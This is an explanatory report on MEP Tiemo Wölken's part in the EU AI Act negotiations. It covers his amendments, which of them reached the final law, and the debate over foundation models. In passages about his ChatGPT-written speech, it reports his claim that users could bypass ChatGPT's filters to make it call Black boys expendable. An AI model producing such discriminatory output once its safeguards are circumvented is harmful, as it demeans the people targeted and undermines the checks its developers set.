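# Tiemo Wölken's role and positions in the EU AI Act negotiations

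## What was Tiemo Wölken's part in making the AI Act?

Tiemo Wölken (born 1985) is a German lawyer and Social Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since November 2016, when he replaced Matthias Groote. After the 2019 election he moved to the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), where he became coordinator for the Socialists and Democrats, the centre-left group that includes his party, the SPD. He held that post while Parliament worked on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Other members drafted Parliament's position on the Act and negotiated it for his group. Wölken signed 165 amendments, nearly all of them in JURI and many, perhaps all, with colleagues. He also voted for the opinion that JURI sent to the committees in charge of the Act.

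### The Act and its risk tiers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. It forbids some practices, such as using AI to harm people by manipulating them in ways they cannot perceive. High-risk systems, mostly those used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, grading exams or scoring credit, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before anyone may sell them. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a lighter duty of transparency, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at something a machine made. Most other AI carries few duties. The Commission's proposed text, printed beside the committee's changes in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), provided only for voluntary codes of conduct for such AI.

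General-purpose AI can be used for many different tasks, so it fits poorly into these tiers, which are based on what a system is for. In its 2023 text, Parliament called the models underlying such systems foundation models, and the final Act has separate rules for them.

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Recital 8 of the proposal, reproduced in Parltrack's *179 Amendments of Nicolae ŞTEFĂNUȚĂ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, defines such a system as one that compares a person's biometric data with a reference database, without its user knowing beforehand whether that person will be present. (Parltrack is an independent database of Parliament's published records, and 2021/0106(COD) is the AI Act's file number.) "Real-time" systems identify people live, and "post" systems do so afterwards from recordings. The Commission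 wanted to ban the police from using real-time systems in public places, with three exceptions. Recital 19, reproduced in Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2021/0106(COD)*, lists these as the search for victims of crime, certain threats to life or threats of terrorism, and the pursuit of people suspected of certain offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

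### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council of member states then had to agree on one text. Parliament first had to decide which committees would lead. An early briefing on the proposal, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists the Internal Market Committee (IMCO) as provisionally responsible and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur (the member who drafts the text). In December 2021 Parliament announced that IMCO would share the lead with the Civil Liberties Committee (LIBE), and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache joined Benifei as co-rapporteur. The two published a draft report in April 2022.

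JURI adopted its opinion on 5 September 2022. The lead committees' report followed in May 2023, and according to Parltrack, the full Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. That vote opened the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. The negotiators met in June, July, September and October 2023 (European Parliament, 2023) and reached a deal in December. Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

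In March 2026, Parliament's two lead committees voted 101 to 9 in favour of delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. In June, the Irish law firm Matheson reported in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) that Parliament had approved a set of targeted changes to the Act.

### What JURI could do

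Only the lead committees write the report on which the full Parliament votes. A committee that gives an opinion adopts its own amendments and asks the lead committees to take them into account, but the lead committees are usually free not to. In a draft of their voting list, published by the German news service Europe.Table (2023), JURI's fifth amendment, which would have added the environment to the interests that recital 13 protects, is one of many that "fall". An amendment falls, without a separate vote, if a compromise text on the same passage has already passed. The compromise may contain the same idea, but JURI's wording never had a vote of its own.

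JURI had somewhat more weight than that, because it was an "associated" committee. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022), on the same proposal, gives Rule 57 of Parliament's rules of procedure as the basis for this status. Under that rule, the committees divide up the text, and the lead committee must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote on matters within the associated committee's exclusive competence. The procedure page of JURI's opinion gives the date of the associated status, 16 December 2021, but does not list the articles under JURI's exclusive competence. The opinion's contents do not show the division either, because JURI proposed changes throughout the text, from the opening recitals to supervision, codes of conduct and legal remedies. It is therefore unsafe to assume that any particular JURI amendment bound the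 lead committees.

JURI appointed Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, as rapporteur for the opinion in January 2022. It discussed the file three times by the end of March and adopted the opinion in September by 17 votes to 1, with Cornelia Ernst of the Left casting the only vote against. Wölken voted in favour, as did the two other Social Democrats in the roll call, René Repasi and Lara Wolters. The majority ranged from the Greens to the far right, so a vote in favour is little evidence of what any one member wanted from the law.

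### Coordinator and shadow rapporteur

A group coordinator runs a political group's business in one committee. The coordinator helps decide which member takes which file, prepares the group's line for votes and speaks for the group on the committee's work as a whole. A shadow rapporteur has the narrower job of negotiating the wording of one text with the rapporteur, and usually has more influence over that text than the coordinator. One person can do both jobs, on different files or on the same one.

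Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member, was the Socialists and Democrats' shadow rapporteur on the JURI opinion. Parltrack's *14 Shadow opinions of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO* lists it, along with the Culture Committee's opinion on the same proposal. Wölken voted on the JURI opinion in the committee's roll call of September 2022, but García del Blanco is not listed there and so did not vote.

Parltrack's page for Wölken on the AI Act lists only amendments, with no shadow role or plenary speech. This absence is weak evidence by itself, but Parltrack does list such roles for other members. Emmanuel Maurel of the Left has a shadow role for this same opinion, and Parltrack's *Activities of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the Danish liberal's shadow role and her speech in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023. Wölken did not shadow the lead committees' report either. Parltrack's *7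 Shadow reports of Tiemo WÖLKEN* covers subjects from carbon removals to standard essential patents, and the only report about AI concerns intellectual property.

Wölken's group would have had influence over the Act without him, because Benifei, one of the two MEPs who drafted Parliament's position, belonged to it. As coordinator, Wölken may have contributed a lot or a little in group meetings or in talks with Benifei's office, but amendment lists don't record that kind of work.

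### His work on AI before the Act

Wölken had already worked on AI for some time when the Commission proposed the AI Act. In October 2020 Parliament adopted three non-binding resolutions that set out what it wanted from future AI law on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. García del Blanco was rapporteur for the ethics resolution, which asked the Commission for binding rules.

Wölken commented on the draft as coordinator when JURI voted on it. In the S&D Group's *S&Ds: With binding standards on ethics, we can make AI safer*, he described the task as balancing the need to protect citizens and earn their trust with support for innovation. He called the proposed framework "a cautious but determined first step" and named governance, the right to redress and the protection of whistle-blowers as further concerns. The endorsement is general and fairly conventional, but it is his own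 statement and shows that he supported legal obligations for high-risk AI before the Commission had proposed any.

He had a more direct part in the resolution on intellectual property, as his group's shadow rapporteur. Before the plenary vote, in the S&D Group's release *Artificial Intelligence needs to protect consumers and human creators*, he distinguished works that people make with the help of AI from works that AI generates autonomously. He wanted full protection for the rights of human creators. He also wanted data to be "shared and accessible, not owned", so that the technology could develop outside the control of a few large companies. The same release names Evelyne Gebhardt as the group's shadow rapporteur on liability. The third file, ethics, was the closest to the later AI Act and went to García del Blanco.

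### The 165 amendments

Parltrack's *165 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* is the fullest evidence of what Wölken supported during the negotiations. He and his colleagues tabled 164 of them in JURI, in a file dated 24 March 2022. The remaining one, number 3241, is in the lead committees' file of 13 June 2022 and would have classified AI systems that deliver online advertising as high-risk.

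The total overstates the number of separate ideas. Some amendments add whole articles, while others change a word or a title. Dozens serve a single proposal, to create a European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence in place of the advisory board the Commission had planned, because each mention of the board needed its own amendment. A nearly identical sentence on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, appears in five different articles.

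Wölken tabled at least some of the amendments jointly. The European Parliament's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2022) prints the signatories above each amendment. Amendments 310, 319, 320 and 558 all list García del Blanco, Wölken, Repasi and the Portuguese member Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, in that order. Parltrack credits an amendment to everyone who signed it, so a joint amendment counts once for each signatory. The first thirteen JURI amendments in Wölken's list also appear in Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The four very likely tabled a common package, though the overlap does not prove that all 164 of Wölken's amendments were joint.

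Parliament records who signs an amendment but not who drafts it, and in practice advisers do much of the drafting. Some signs suggest that García del Blanco wrote the package. He was the shadow rapporteur, and his name comes first in a list that is not alphabetical. The content also resembles what he had asked for in 2020. In the release on the ethics vote, he called for a European agency for AI, "full digital literacy" and duties on "developers, deployers and users". The 2022 amendments contain all of this, including the same three terms, and one of them, on recital 5, cites the ethics resolution. But the package also covers redress and whistle-blowers, which Wölken had singled out in that release. By then these were positions of the group, and any of the four could have supplied them.

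In September 2025 JURI members tabled amendments to a report by Voss on copyright and generative AI. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Wölken first, ahead of seven colleagues including Repasi and Benifei. No rule makes the first signatory the author, but the contrast with the order of names in 2022 fits a division of labour in which Wölken led for the group on intellectual property and García del Blanco on the AI Act.

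Wölken's name rarely appears in the work of the lead committees, where Parliament settled its position. The draft voting list names twelve Social Democrats as signatories of Amendment 780, which would have inserted a new opening paragraph in Article 1. They include Benifei, Repasi and Leitão-Marques, but not Wölken. Repasi and Leitão-Marques also signed many other amendments in these committees, on subjects such as labour law and the energy use of data centres, while Parltrack credits Wölken with the one on advertising.

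Signing an amendment commits a member to its text. Wölken could have left his name off any of these amendments, and as coordinator he almost certainly knew the group's line when he signed them. They are good evidence of what he was prepared to support in March 2022, but much weaker evidence of which ideas he came up with or cared about most.

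## Which rights and duties did he propose, and which became law?

Wölken's amendments would have given new rights to people affected by AI and placed new duties on everyone who develops or deploys it. Two of his twelve main proposals, protection for whistle-blowers and collective actions on behalf of consumers, are in the final Act almost unchanged. Five others, on AI literacy, risk assessment, explanations, complaints and national rules, became law in a narrower or weaker form. His principles for all AI systems remain only as non-binding principles in a recital. The Act does not contain the other four: a right to take the supervisory authority to court, representation by non-profit bodies, an independent EU agency and high-risk status for online advertising.

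The table compares the amendments with JURI's opinion, Parliament's position of June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024), and the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Proposal (amendment) | JURI opinion, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for all AI, with mandatory codes of conduct (502) | Principles kept, codes voluntary | Operators to make every effort to follow principles | Non-binding principles in recital 27, voluntary codes |
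| AI literacy (505) | Kept, nearly word for word | Kept | Article 4, for staff and others operating the system |
| Risk self-assessment by all deployers (576) | Users of high-risk systems only | Deployers of high-risk systems | Article 27, some deployers of high-risk systems |
| Right to an explanation (882) | Kept for all AI systems | High-risk systems only | Article 86, listed high-risk systems only |
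| Right to complain, with deadlines of three and six months (884) | Kept with both deadlines | Kept without the six-month deadline | Article 85, no deadlines |
| Right to go to court against the authority (885) | Kept | Kept | Absent |
| Representation by a non-profit body (886) | No separate right | Absent | Absent |
| Representative actions (887) | Kept | Kept | Article 110 |
| Whistle-blower protection (859) | Absent | Included | Article 87 |
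| European Agency for Data and AI (from 780) | Stronger Board, later review of the need for an agency | Independent AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission |
| Stricter national rules (441) | Absent | For workers | Mainly for workers, Article 2(11) |
| Online advertising as high-risk (3241) | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### Principles and AI literacy

Amendment 502 would have added an article on "trustworthy AI" with nine principles, including fairness, human oversight, privacy and environmental sustainability (European Parliament, 2022). The principles would have applied to every AI system in the EU. Developers and deployers would have had to write a code of conduct explaining how they followed the principles, and then complete a "trustworthy AI technology assessment". Amendment 871 would have required them to put a named person in charge of the code. Amendment 852 would have made a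 breach of the principles another reason an authority could give for restricting a system.

Developers of low-risk systems would still have needed a code of conduct, but they could have chosen whether to follow the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Industry objects that duties of this kind undermine a law based on risk. A shop that uses AI to filter spam or forecast its stock would have to write and monitor a code of conduct for software that endangers nobody, and small firms would feel the cost most. The case for general principles is that a harmful use missing from the high-risk list would face few rules under the Act until someone added it. That is a good reason to have some common standard, but a weaker reason to require a code of conduct for every low-risk system.

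JURI reduced the nine principles to six and encouraged, but did not require, codes of conduct for lower-risk systems. The lead committees kept the same six headings and, according to the summary in *Artificial intelligence act*, wanted operators to "make every effort" to follow the principles. Recital 27 of the final Act lists seven principles from the Commission's expert group on AI and calls them non-binding. Article 95 encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes.

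A leftover reference in JURI's opinion suggests that the committee worked from the Social Democrats' text. The committee wanted guidelines on the "trustworthy AI technical assessment referred to in Article 4a", but its own Article 4a no longer contained that assessment. Amendment 817, which Wölken signed, has almost exactly the same phrase. JURI's drafters very probably copied it into the compromise and overlooked that the reference no longer applied.

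Amendment 505, on AI literacy, became law in part. Its first part would have had the EU and member states promote education and training in AI, and its second would have required developers and deployers to ensure that their own staff knew enough about the systems they worked with. JURI adopted both parts with small changes. Article 4 of the final Act keeps the second, including the instruction to consider people's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training", but softens the duty by requiring companies to act only "to their best extent". Although the wording is very similar, the documents do not show who defended the article in the trilogues, and three colleagues had signed the amendment with Wölken.

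### Risk assessment by deployers

Amendment 576 in Parltrack's list would have required every deployer to check whether its AI system was prohibited or high-risk. The deployer would have had to describe the system and the people it might affect, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. It would also have had to consider whether those people could opt out, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, and whether the deployer had much more power or knowledge than they did. It would have had to keep a record of this assessment for as long as the system existed.

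JURI replaced this with a risk assessment by users of high-risk systems, to the extent that they controlled the system. Parliament's 2023 text required deployers of nearly all high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The final Article 27 is narrower, covering public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These later versions also have a different purpose. Amendment 576 was partly meant to identify high-risk systems, whereas Article 27 applies only after somebody has classified the system. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that Article 27 came from Amendment 576.

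### The right to an explanation

Wölken alone signed amendment 882, on the right to an explanation. García del Blanco and Repasi signed amendment 883, which is identical except for one more exception. It would have excluded AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting "criminal offences or other unlawful behaviour". A person singled out by a police risk-scoring system could therefore have had no right to an explanation under 883. The words "other unlawful behaviour" might have extended the exception to benefit fraud or tax evasion. Wölken's version would have kept the right in these cases, unless another EU or national law restricted it and provided other safeguards.

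The European Parliament's file gives no reason for the split, which may be a clerical accident. But because the difference is substantive, it is the best evidence in the package that Wölken's view differed from his colleagues'. A smaller example is amendment 427, which the other three signed without him. Under it, the authorities would have been asked to respect the "confidentiality and property" of data, and Wölken had said in 2020 that data should not be owned.

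The opinion and the final Act are both closer to Wölken's version on police exceptions. Neither has a general exception for law enforcement in its article on explanations, though both allow other laws to restrict the right to an explanation. This does not prove that he persuaded anyone, since Emmanuel Maurel of the Left had also proposed such a right without a police exception.

Amendment 882 would have required the deployer to explain a decision by disclosing its logic, the main parameters and their relative weight, the data about the person, and any inferences drawn from that data. This is easy for a scoring formula with fixed weights but much harder for a large neural network, where no single number expresses how much, say, a gap in employment counted. JURI acknowledged the problem in a recital providing that a system that cannot explain its decision should "clearly state" this.

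JURI kept the right to an explanation for all AI systems but left out the relative weights. Parliament's 2023 text limited the right to high-risk systems. Article 86 of the Act covers only decisions based on AI systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not mention the input data.

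### Complaints, courts and collective action

Amendment 884 would have let people harmed by an AI system complain to a supervisory authority. The authority would have had to give a preliminary response within three months and a decision within six. Amendment 885 would have let them take the authority to court if it missed either deadline. Amendment 886 would have allowed a non-profit body to exercise these rights for them, or to complain without a mandate.

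Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed similar rights to Wölken's group, with the same deadlines. JURI's article on court action includes remedies such as repair, replacement and price reduction, which appear in Lagodinsky's amendment 861 but not in the Social Democrats' text. The committee evidently combined several members' proposals.

In 2023, Parliament kept the rights to complain and to go to court. It dropped the six-month limit, but people could still have gone to court if the authority failed to report on their complaint within three months. Article 85 of the final Act is much weaker. It requires the market surveillance authority to take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but the Act sets no deadline. The Act also contains no separate right to sue an inactive authority, so complainants depend on national law and other EU rules.

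Article 85 is broader than amendment 884 in one respect, because it lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain, whether or not the system harmed them. A campaign group can therefore complain in its own name, which achieves part of the purpose of amendment 886. However, the Act does not give victims a general right to appoint such a group as their representative.

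Amendments 887 and 859 are short cross-references to existing directives. Amendment 887 added the AI Act to the list of laws under which approved bodies can bring actions on behalf of consumers. JURI adopted it unchanged, and Article 110 of the Act now has the same effect. Amendment 859 extended EU whistle-blower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. JURI's opinion has no such article, but Parliament's 2023 text and the final Act do, so the protection must have reached the law by another route. Both proposals were probably easy to accept because they required no new institution or procedure.

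### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a private company rejects a job applicant because an AI system gave her CV a low score. Under Wölken's amendments, the company would first have assessed the system's risks and written a code of conduct. It would have had to tell her that the decision relied on AI. She could have asked for an explanation and learned, for example, that the system gave great weight to a two-year gap in her employment and inferred from it that she was unreliable. She could also have objected to the decision under amendment 502. If she believed the system broke the Act, she could have complained to the authority, which would have had to decide within six months, and asked a non-profit body to act for her.

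The final Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so a woman rejected for a job by an employer using an AI system has some of these rights. The employer must tell her that it uses the system. If she considers that the rejection harmed her fundamental rights, for instance because the system discriminates against women who have taken time off for children, she can ask for an explanation under Article 86. The employer does not have to disclose the weight of each factor. She can also complain under Article 85, but the authority has no deadline for handling the complaint. An ordinary private employer does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment. EU data protection law and national discrimination law may give her more protection than the AI Act does.

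The two versions would differ more if the company instead used AI to decide which customers received a refund. The Act does not list refunds as a high-risk use, so Article 86 would not apply. Wölken's version would still have given customers the right to an explanation if being refused a refund significantly affected them.

### The agency and national rules

The proposed European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence would have run the database of high-risk systems, issued guidelines, and supervised and fined EU institutions that used AI. It would also have been a contact point for people whose national authorities had failed to enforce their rights. Consumer groups, trade unions, companies and academics would have advised it through a permanent group.

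In Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, Voss proposed a central body, a European Council for AI, and suggested that its work might fit "in the framework of an agency". JURI chose to strengthen the advisory Board by giving it legal personality, its own secretariat and the power to settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions. Some of the wording, including a "strong mandate" and "sufficient resources and skilled personnel", came from the agency amendments with little change. Within three years of the Act's application, the Commission would assess whether an agency was needed.

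Parliament went further in 2023 and proposed an independent AI Office in Brussels. The final Act also has an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission. This avoided founding a new agency, but the Office lacks the independence that the amendments had specified. The Act also provides for a Board of member states' representatives.

Amendment 441 would have allowed member states to add national rules on the use of AI to protect health, the environment, fundamental rights or democracy, provided that these did not contradict the Act. This was in tension with the purpose of a single European law. Another amendment that Wölken signed, to recital 2, kept the Commission's warning that different national rules could fragment the market. JURI did not adopt amendment 441. Its opinion instead encouraged national flexibility to support research, which is nearly the opposite of stricter protection. The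 final Act lets member states protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, but it does not include the general permission proposed in amendment 441.

### Online advertising

Amendment 3241 would have classified every AI system "for the delivery of online advertising to internet users" as high-risk, whether the advertisement was for shoes, a payday loan or a political party. Automated systems deliver much online advertising, so the amendment would have had a very wide effect.

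Parliament's 2023 position was narrower, adding only systems for influencing voters and the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list. The final Act kept only the systems for influencing voters. It also covers the targeting of job advertisements, but this did not come from amendment 3241, because the Commission's original list already included "advertising vacancies".

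### Voss's exceptions

The opinion that Wölken and nearly all the committee voted for contained much less than he had asked for. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022), Voss had introduced two exceptions into it, one for research and one for AI that businesses use only with other businesses. Voss also wanted to clarify responsibilities so that companies did not face duplicate controls.

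The research exception covered work done before a system went on the market, if that work respected fundamental rights and EU law. The business exception, as printed in the opinion, exempted systems used in a "strictly business-to-business environment" from the high-risk requirements, but only if they posed no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights.

Voss's concern was reasonable in many cases. Software that predicts when a factory's machines will need repair may never affect a member of the public. But the condition attached to the exception made it hard to apply, because a company would have to assess the risks before it could know that it was exempt, and it would have an interest in finding none. Businesses sell recruitment software to other businesses, for example, but the people it affects are job applicants.

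Voss wanted exceptions for research and for business-to-business AI. The final Act exempts research but has no general exception for business-to-business AI. A related provision in Article 6 lets providers show, under certain conditions, that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk.

### The 2026 amending regulation

The EU changed the Act before most of the high-risk rules applied. *Artificial intelligence act* reports that Parliament adopted its position on the changes in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. These totals do not show how Wölken voted. The resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply.

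The regulation postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, including the employer's in the recruitment example. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when standards and guidance became available, while Parliament wanted fixed dates. *Projects & Resources*, an account of the negotiations by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, gives the dates in Parliament's draft report as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

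The Commission had also proposed to end companies' duty to ensure AI literacy. Instead, the Commission and member states would encourage companies to train their staff. Amendment 505 had contained both a public duty to promote literacy and a duty on companies. Only the duty on companies became law, in Article 4, and the Commission's change would have removed it. The summary published with the new regulation mentions the delay, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and simpler documentation for smaller firms, but not literacy. It is therefore unclear from the summary whether the regulation includes the Commission's change.

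## How did he want general-purpose AI, including ChatGPT, to be regulated?

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wölken signed amendments on general-purpose AI. The amendments would have required developers to register their systems and give other companies the information they needed to comply with the Act. After ChatGPT appeared, he publicly argued for broader rules that would bind every AI system to principles such as non-discrimination and transparency. The final Act contains a version of the duty to share information but not the binding principles. Wölken has no known public statement on the November 2023 dispute over foundation models, in which the German government, which included his party, opposed Parliament.

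### Systems without a fixed purpose

The Commission's proposal defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intended and described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A large language model can screen CVs, draft poems or answer questions about welfare benefits, even if its developer advertises none of these uses. If an employer used such a model to rank job applicants, the developer could reply that it had never intended this, and the employer would know little about how the model worked.

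Some amendments in Parltrack's list would have made the developer's intentions matter less. Amendment 746, on telling people that they are dealing with a machine, would have covered systems "used" to interact with people instead of those "intended" to do so. Amendment 478 would have made the same change in the definition of intended purpose.

Amendment 760 would have required developers of general-purpose AI to register their systems in the EU's public database and to give deployers and users the information they needed to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Under amendment 467, anyone who adapted a general-purpose system to a specific use would have counted as its developer. A small firm that turned a language model into a tool for ranking applicants would therefore have been responsible for a high-risk system, but it could have demanded information from the company that made the model.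 Amendment 395, to a recital, refers to providing enough information for "tests and analysis on performance, data and usage".

A weakness of this arrangement was that the model's original developer had to supply information but did not have to correct anything. If the small firm found that the model marked down women, the firm might have had no way to retrain it. The amendments also left "general purpose" undefined and were inconsistent about who was covered. Unlike Amendment 760, the recital applied only to systems with high-risk uses "not forbidden by their developer", so a developer might have tried to avoid being covered by banning such uses in its terms of service.

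The recitals in JURI's opinion took a different approach. Recital 57a described general-purpose AI as systems already on the market that "require further training" or need a model from somebody else. ChatGPT would have fitted this description badly because it came with its own model and worked without further training. Recital 57b would have kept open-source AI, which anyone may copy and change, outside the Act until somebody put it into service, and that person would then have taken over the provider's obligations. Amendment 760 had no exception for open-source developers, although amendment 467, like recital 57b, placed much of the responsibility on whoever adapted a system.

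### The ChatGPT speech

On 1 February 2023, Wölken gave a short speech in Parliament's debate on a regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising. The European Parliament's *Pełne sprawozdanie z obrad 1 lutego 2023 r* (2023), the Polish edition of the verbatim record, prints it in the original German. Speaking as a Social Democrat, he said that rules on political advertising should not regulate every political statement. He argued that free expression gave citizens a voice, that Parliament should not equate it with paid advertising, and that too much regulation could endanger political debate online. But he also said that misleading information and conflicts of interest could damage the integrity of political advertising, and that Parliament had to regulate such practices without impairing free expression.

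ChatGPT had written Wölken's speech. According to the German technology site Basic Thinking, he revealed this only at the end, by saying "Danke an ChatGPT" ("thanks to ChatGPT"), and nobody in the chamber had noticed. The printed record does not include the thanks. On 3 February he posted a video on Twitter and wrote that the first AI-written speech in the European Parliament could be called an almost historic moment, but that he cared about something else. He saw a problem in the fact that people could hardly tell an AI had written it.

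The speech was easy to overlook. Other members talked about a public database of advertisements, the use of personal data to target voters and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, while Wölken's text mentioned no provision of the regulation. Leitão-Marques had already made its main point for the group, that free expression differs from paid advertising. The failure to notice that ChatGPT wrote a minute or so of unremarkable prose is weak evidence that it could pass for a politician on a harder subject. The speech is also poor evidence of Wölken's own views on advertising, though he chose to deliver it.

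He later argued that ChatGPT was almost invisible but still made mistakes, because it depended on training data that often contained errors. He said people could also easily bypass its filters and get it, for example, to rate Black boys as expendable, which he called unacceptable. He thought the AI Act could deal with such risks, but that ChatGPT and similar systems would not be covered by the draft as it stood, because technology had overtaken the law before it was adopted. He wanted to make principles such as non-discrimination and transparency mandatory for every AI system.

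He was largely right about the Commission's text, which required a chatbot to disclose that it was a machine but had no rules for the model behind it. The Council's position of December 2022 did include provisions on general-purpose AI, though it left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply. He had signed amendment 502, on principles for all AI, ten months earlier, so ChatGPT gave him a vivid example for a remedy he already supported. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that by early March a second German member had given a speech drafted by ChatGPT, and EU lawmakers were going "back to the drawing board".

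Two of the 2022 amendments also addressed the problem he had demonstrated. Amendment 752 would have extended the labelling of deepfakes to AI-generated text that falsely appeared authentic, and amendment 759 would have required the label by the time people first encountered the content. If these rules had covered speeches in Parliament, his thanks to ChatGPT at the end would have come too late. Article 50 of the final Act requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A politician who reads out such a text as his own would probably qualify for that exception.

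### What the principles would have meant for a chatbot

The principles in amendment 502 would have applied to ChatGPT from its first day on the EU market. This is an advantage because the technology changes faster than legislation.

It would have been hard to decide what counted as a breach. The amendment called for safeguards "to prevent any kind of individual or collective harm". Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that gave racist answers to ordinary questions, but also one that did so only after a user had spent an hour defeating its filters. No developer could meet such a standard, so somebody would have had to decide which tests to run and how many failures to tolerate. The amendment gave part of this work to Europe's standards bodies, which would have had to take the principles into account when they wrote technical standards.

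Transparency is just as open to interpretation. It could mean telling users that they are talking to a machine, publishing the sources of the training data, or explaining why the model gave a particular answer, which nobody could do for a large language model in 2023. It was also unclear how developers, deployers and users would share the blame for a discriminatory answer, since the principles applied to all of them.

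### Article 28b

Parliament's position of June 2023 was more specific. Article 28b required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources for bias, and involve independent experts in evaluating the model. It also included the two duties in amendment 760, which were to register the model and to give documentation and instructions to the companies that built on it. Developers of models that generated text, images or similar content also had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These requirements applied to open-source models too.

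These duties addressed Wölken's complaints about ChatGPT better than general principles did, because they required the developer to examine the data and test the model before release. But the duty on illegal output might not have covered generated text calling some children expendable, which is abhorrent but not necessarily illegal.

Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, objected to the article in a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament. He argued that nobody could foresee the costs and that they would make even the use of open-source foundation models problematic. He also objected to the technical documentation, the copyright summary and the evaluations with outside experts.

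### The dispute of November 2023

In October 2023 Spain, which was leading the Council's negotiations, proposed tiered rules. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would have had transparency duties, with further requirements for "very capable" ones. Germany, France and Italy then turned against binding rules for models. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says they were under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the resulting deadlock to 10 November.

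The three governments proposed an alternative in a joint paper, which Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* quotes as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They wanted this because they believed the risks lay in the uses of AI and not in the technology. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that companies would have published data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would have drawn up guidelines, and companies would have had some leeway over sanctions.

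The German digital industry association Bitkom supported the paper. It argued that a model's size is no measure of its risk, that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of everything others build with its model, and that strict rules would drive companies and experts abroad. According to the Christian Democrats' motion in the Bundestag (CDU/CSU-Fraktion), Europe was already far behind, with about 73 per cent of foundation models coming from the United States and 15 per cent from China.

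The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) replied that correcting an error once in the model is better than correcting it a thousand times in the products built on it. He cited a study that put compliance costs at roughly 1 per cent of development costs for fairly advanced models, though fixed costs would take a larger share of a small developer's budget. His main argument is still strong when the fault lies in the model. A landlord who uses a chatbot to choose tenants is responsible for that choice, but cannot remove a bias the model acquired in training. Wölken had complained about training data and filters, which are largely under the developer's control.

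Parliament rejected the joint paper, and its negotiators cancelled a meeting planned for 20 November, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Wölken's reaction is unknown, although his website or his group's may record it. The SPD led the German government in coalition with the Greens and the liberal FDP, which gave him a reason to avoid a public quarrel, so any silence would not be evidence that he agreed. Not everyone in the SPD shared the government's line at every stage. In June the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* had welcomed Parliament's position, including its stronger protection of fundamental rights.

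Amendment 502 and the governments' joint paper both relied on mandatory codes of conduct. But only the amendment put principles in the law itself, and an authority could have restricted a system that breached them. Wölken's February demand for mandatory principles is therefore hard to reconcile with the governments' plan.

### The final rules

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to the law firm GÖRG (2023). It also introduced a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risks". The negotiators apparently settled the matter at the first meeting of the final trilogue in December, Henning reported in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*.

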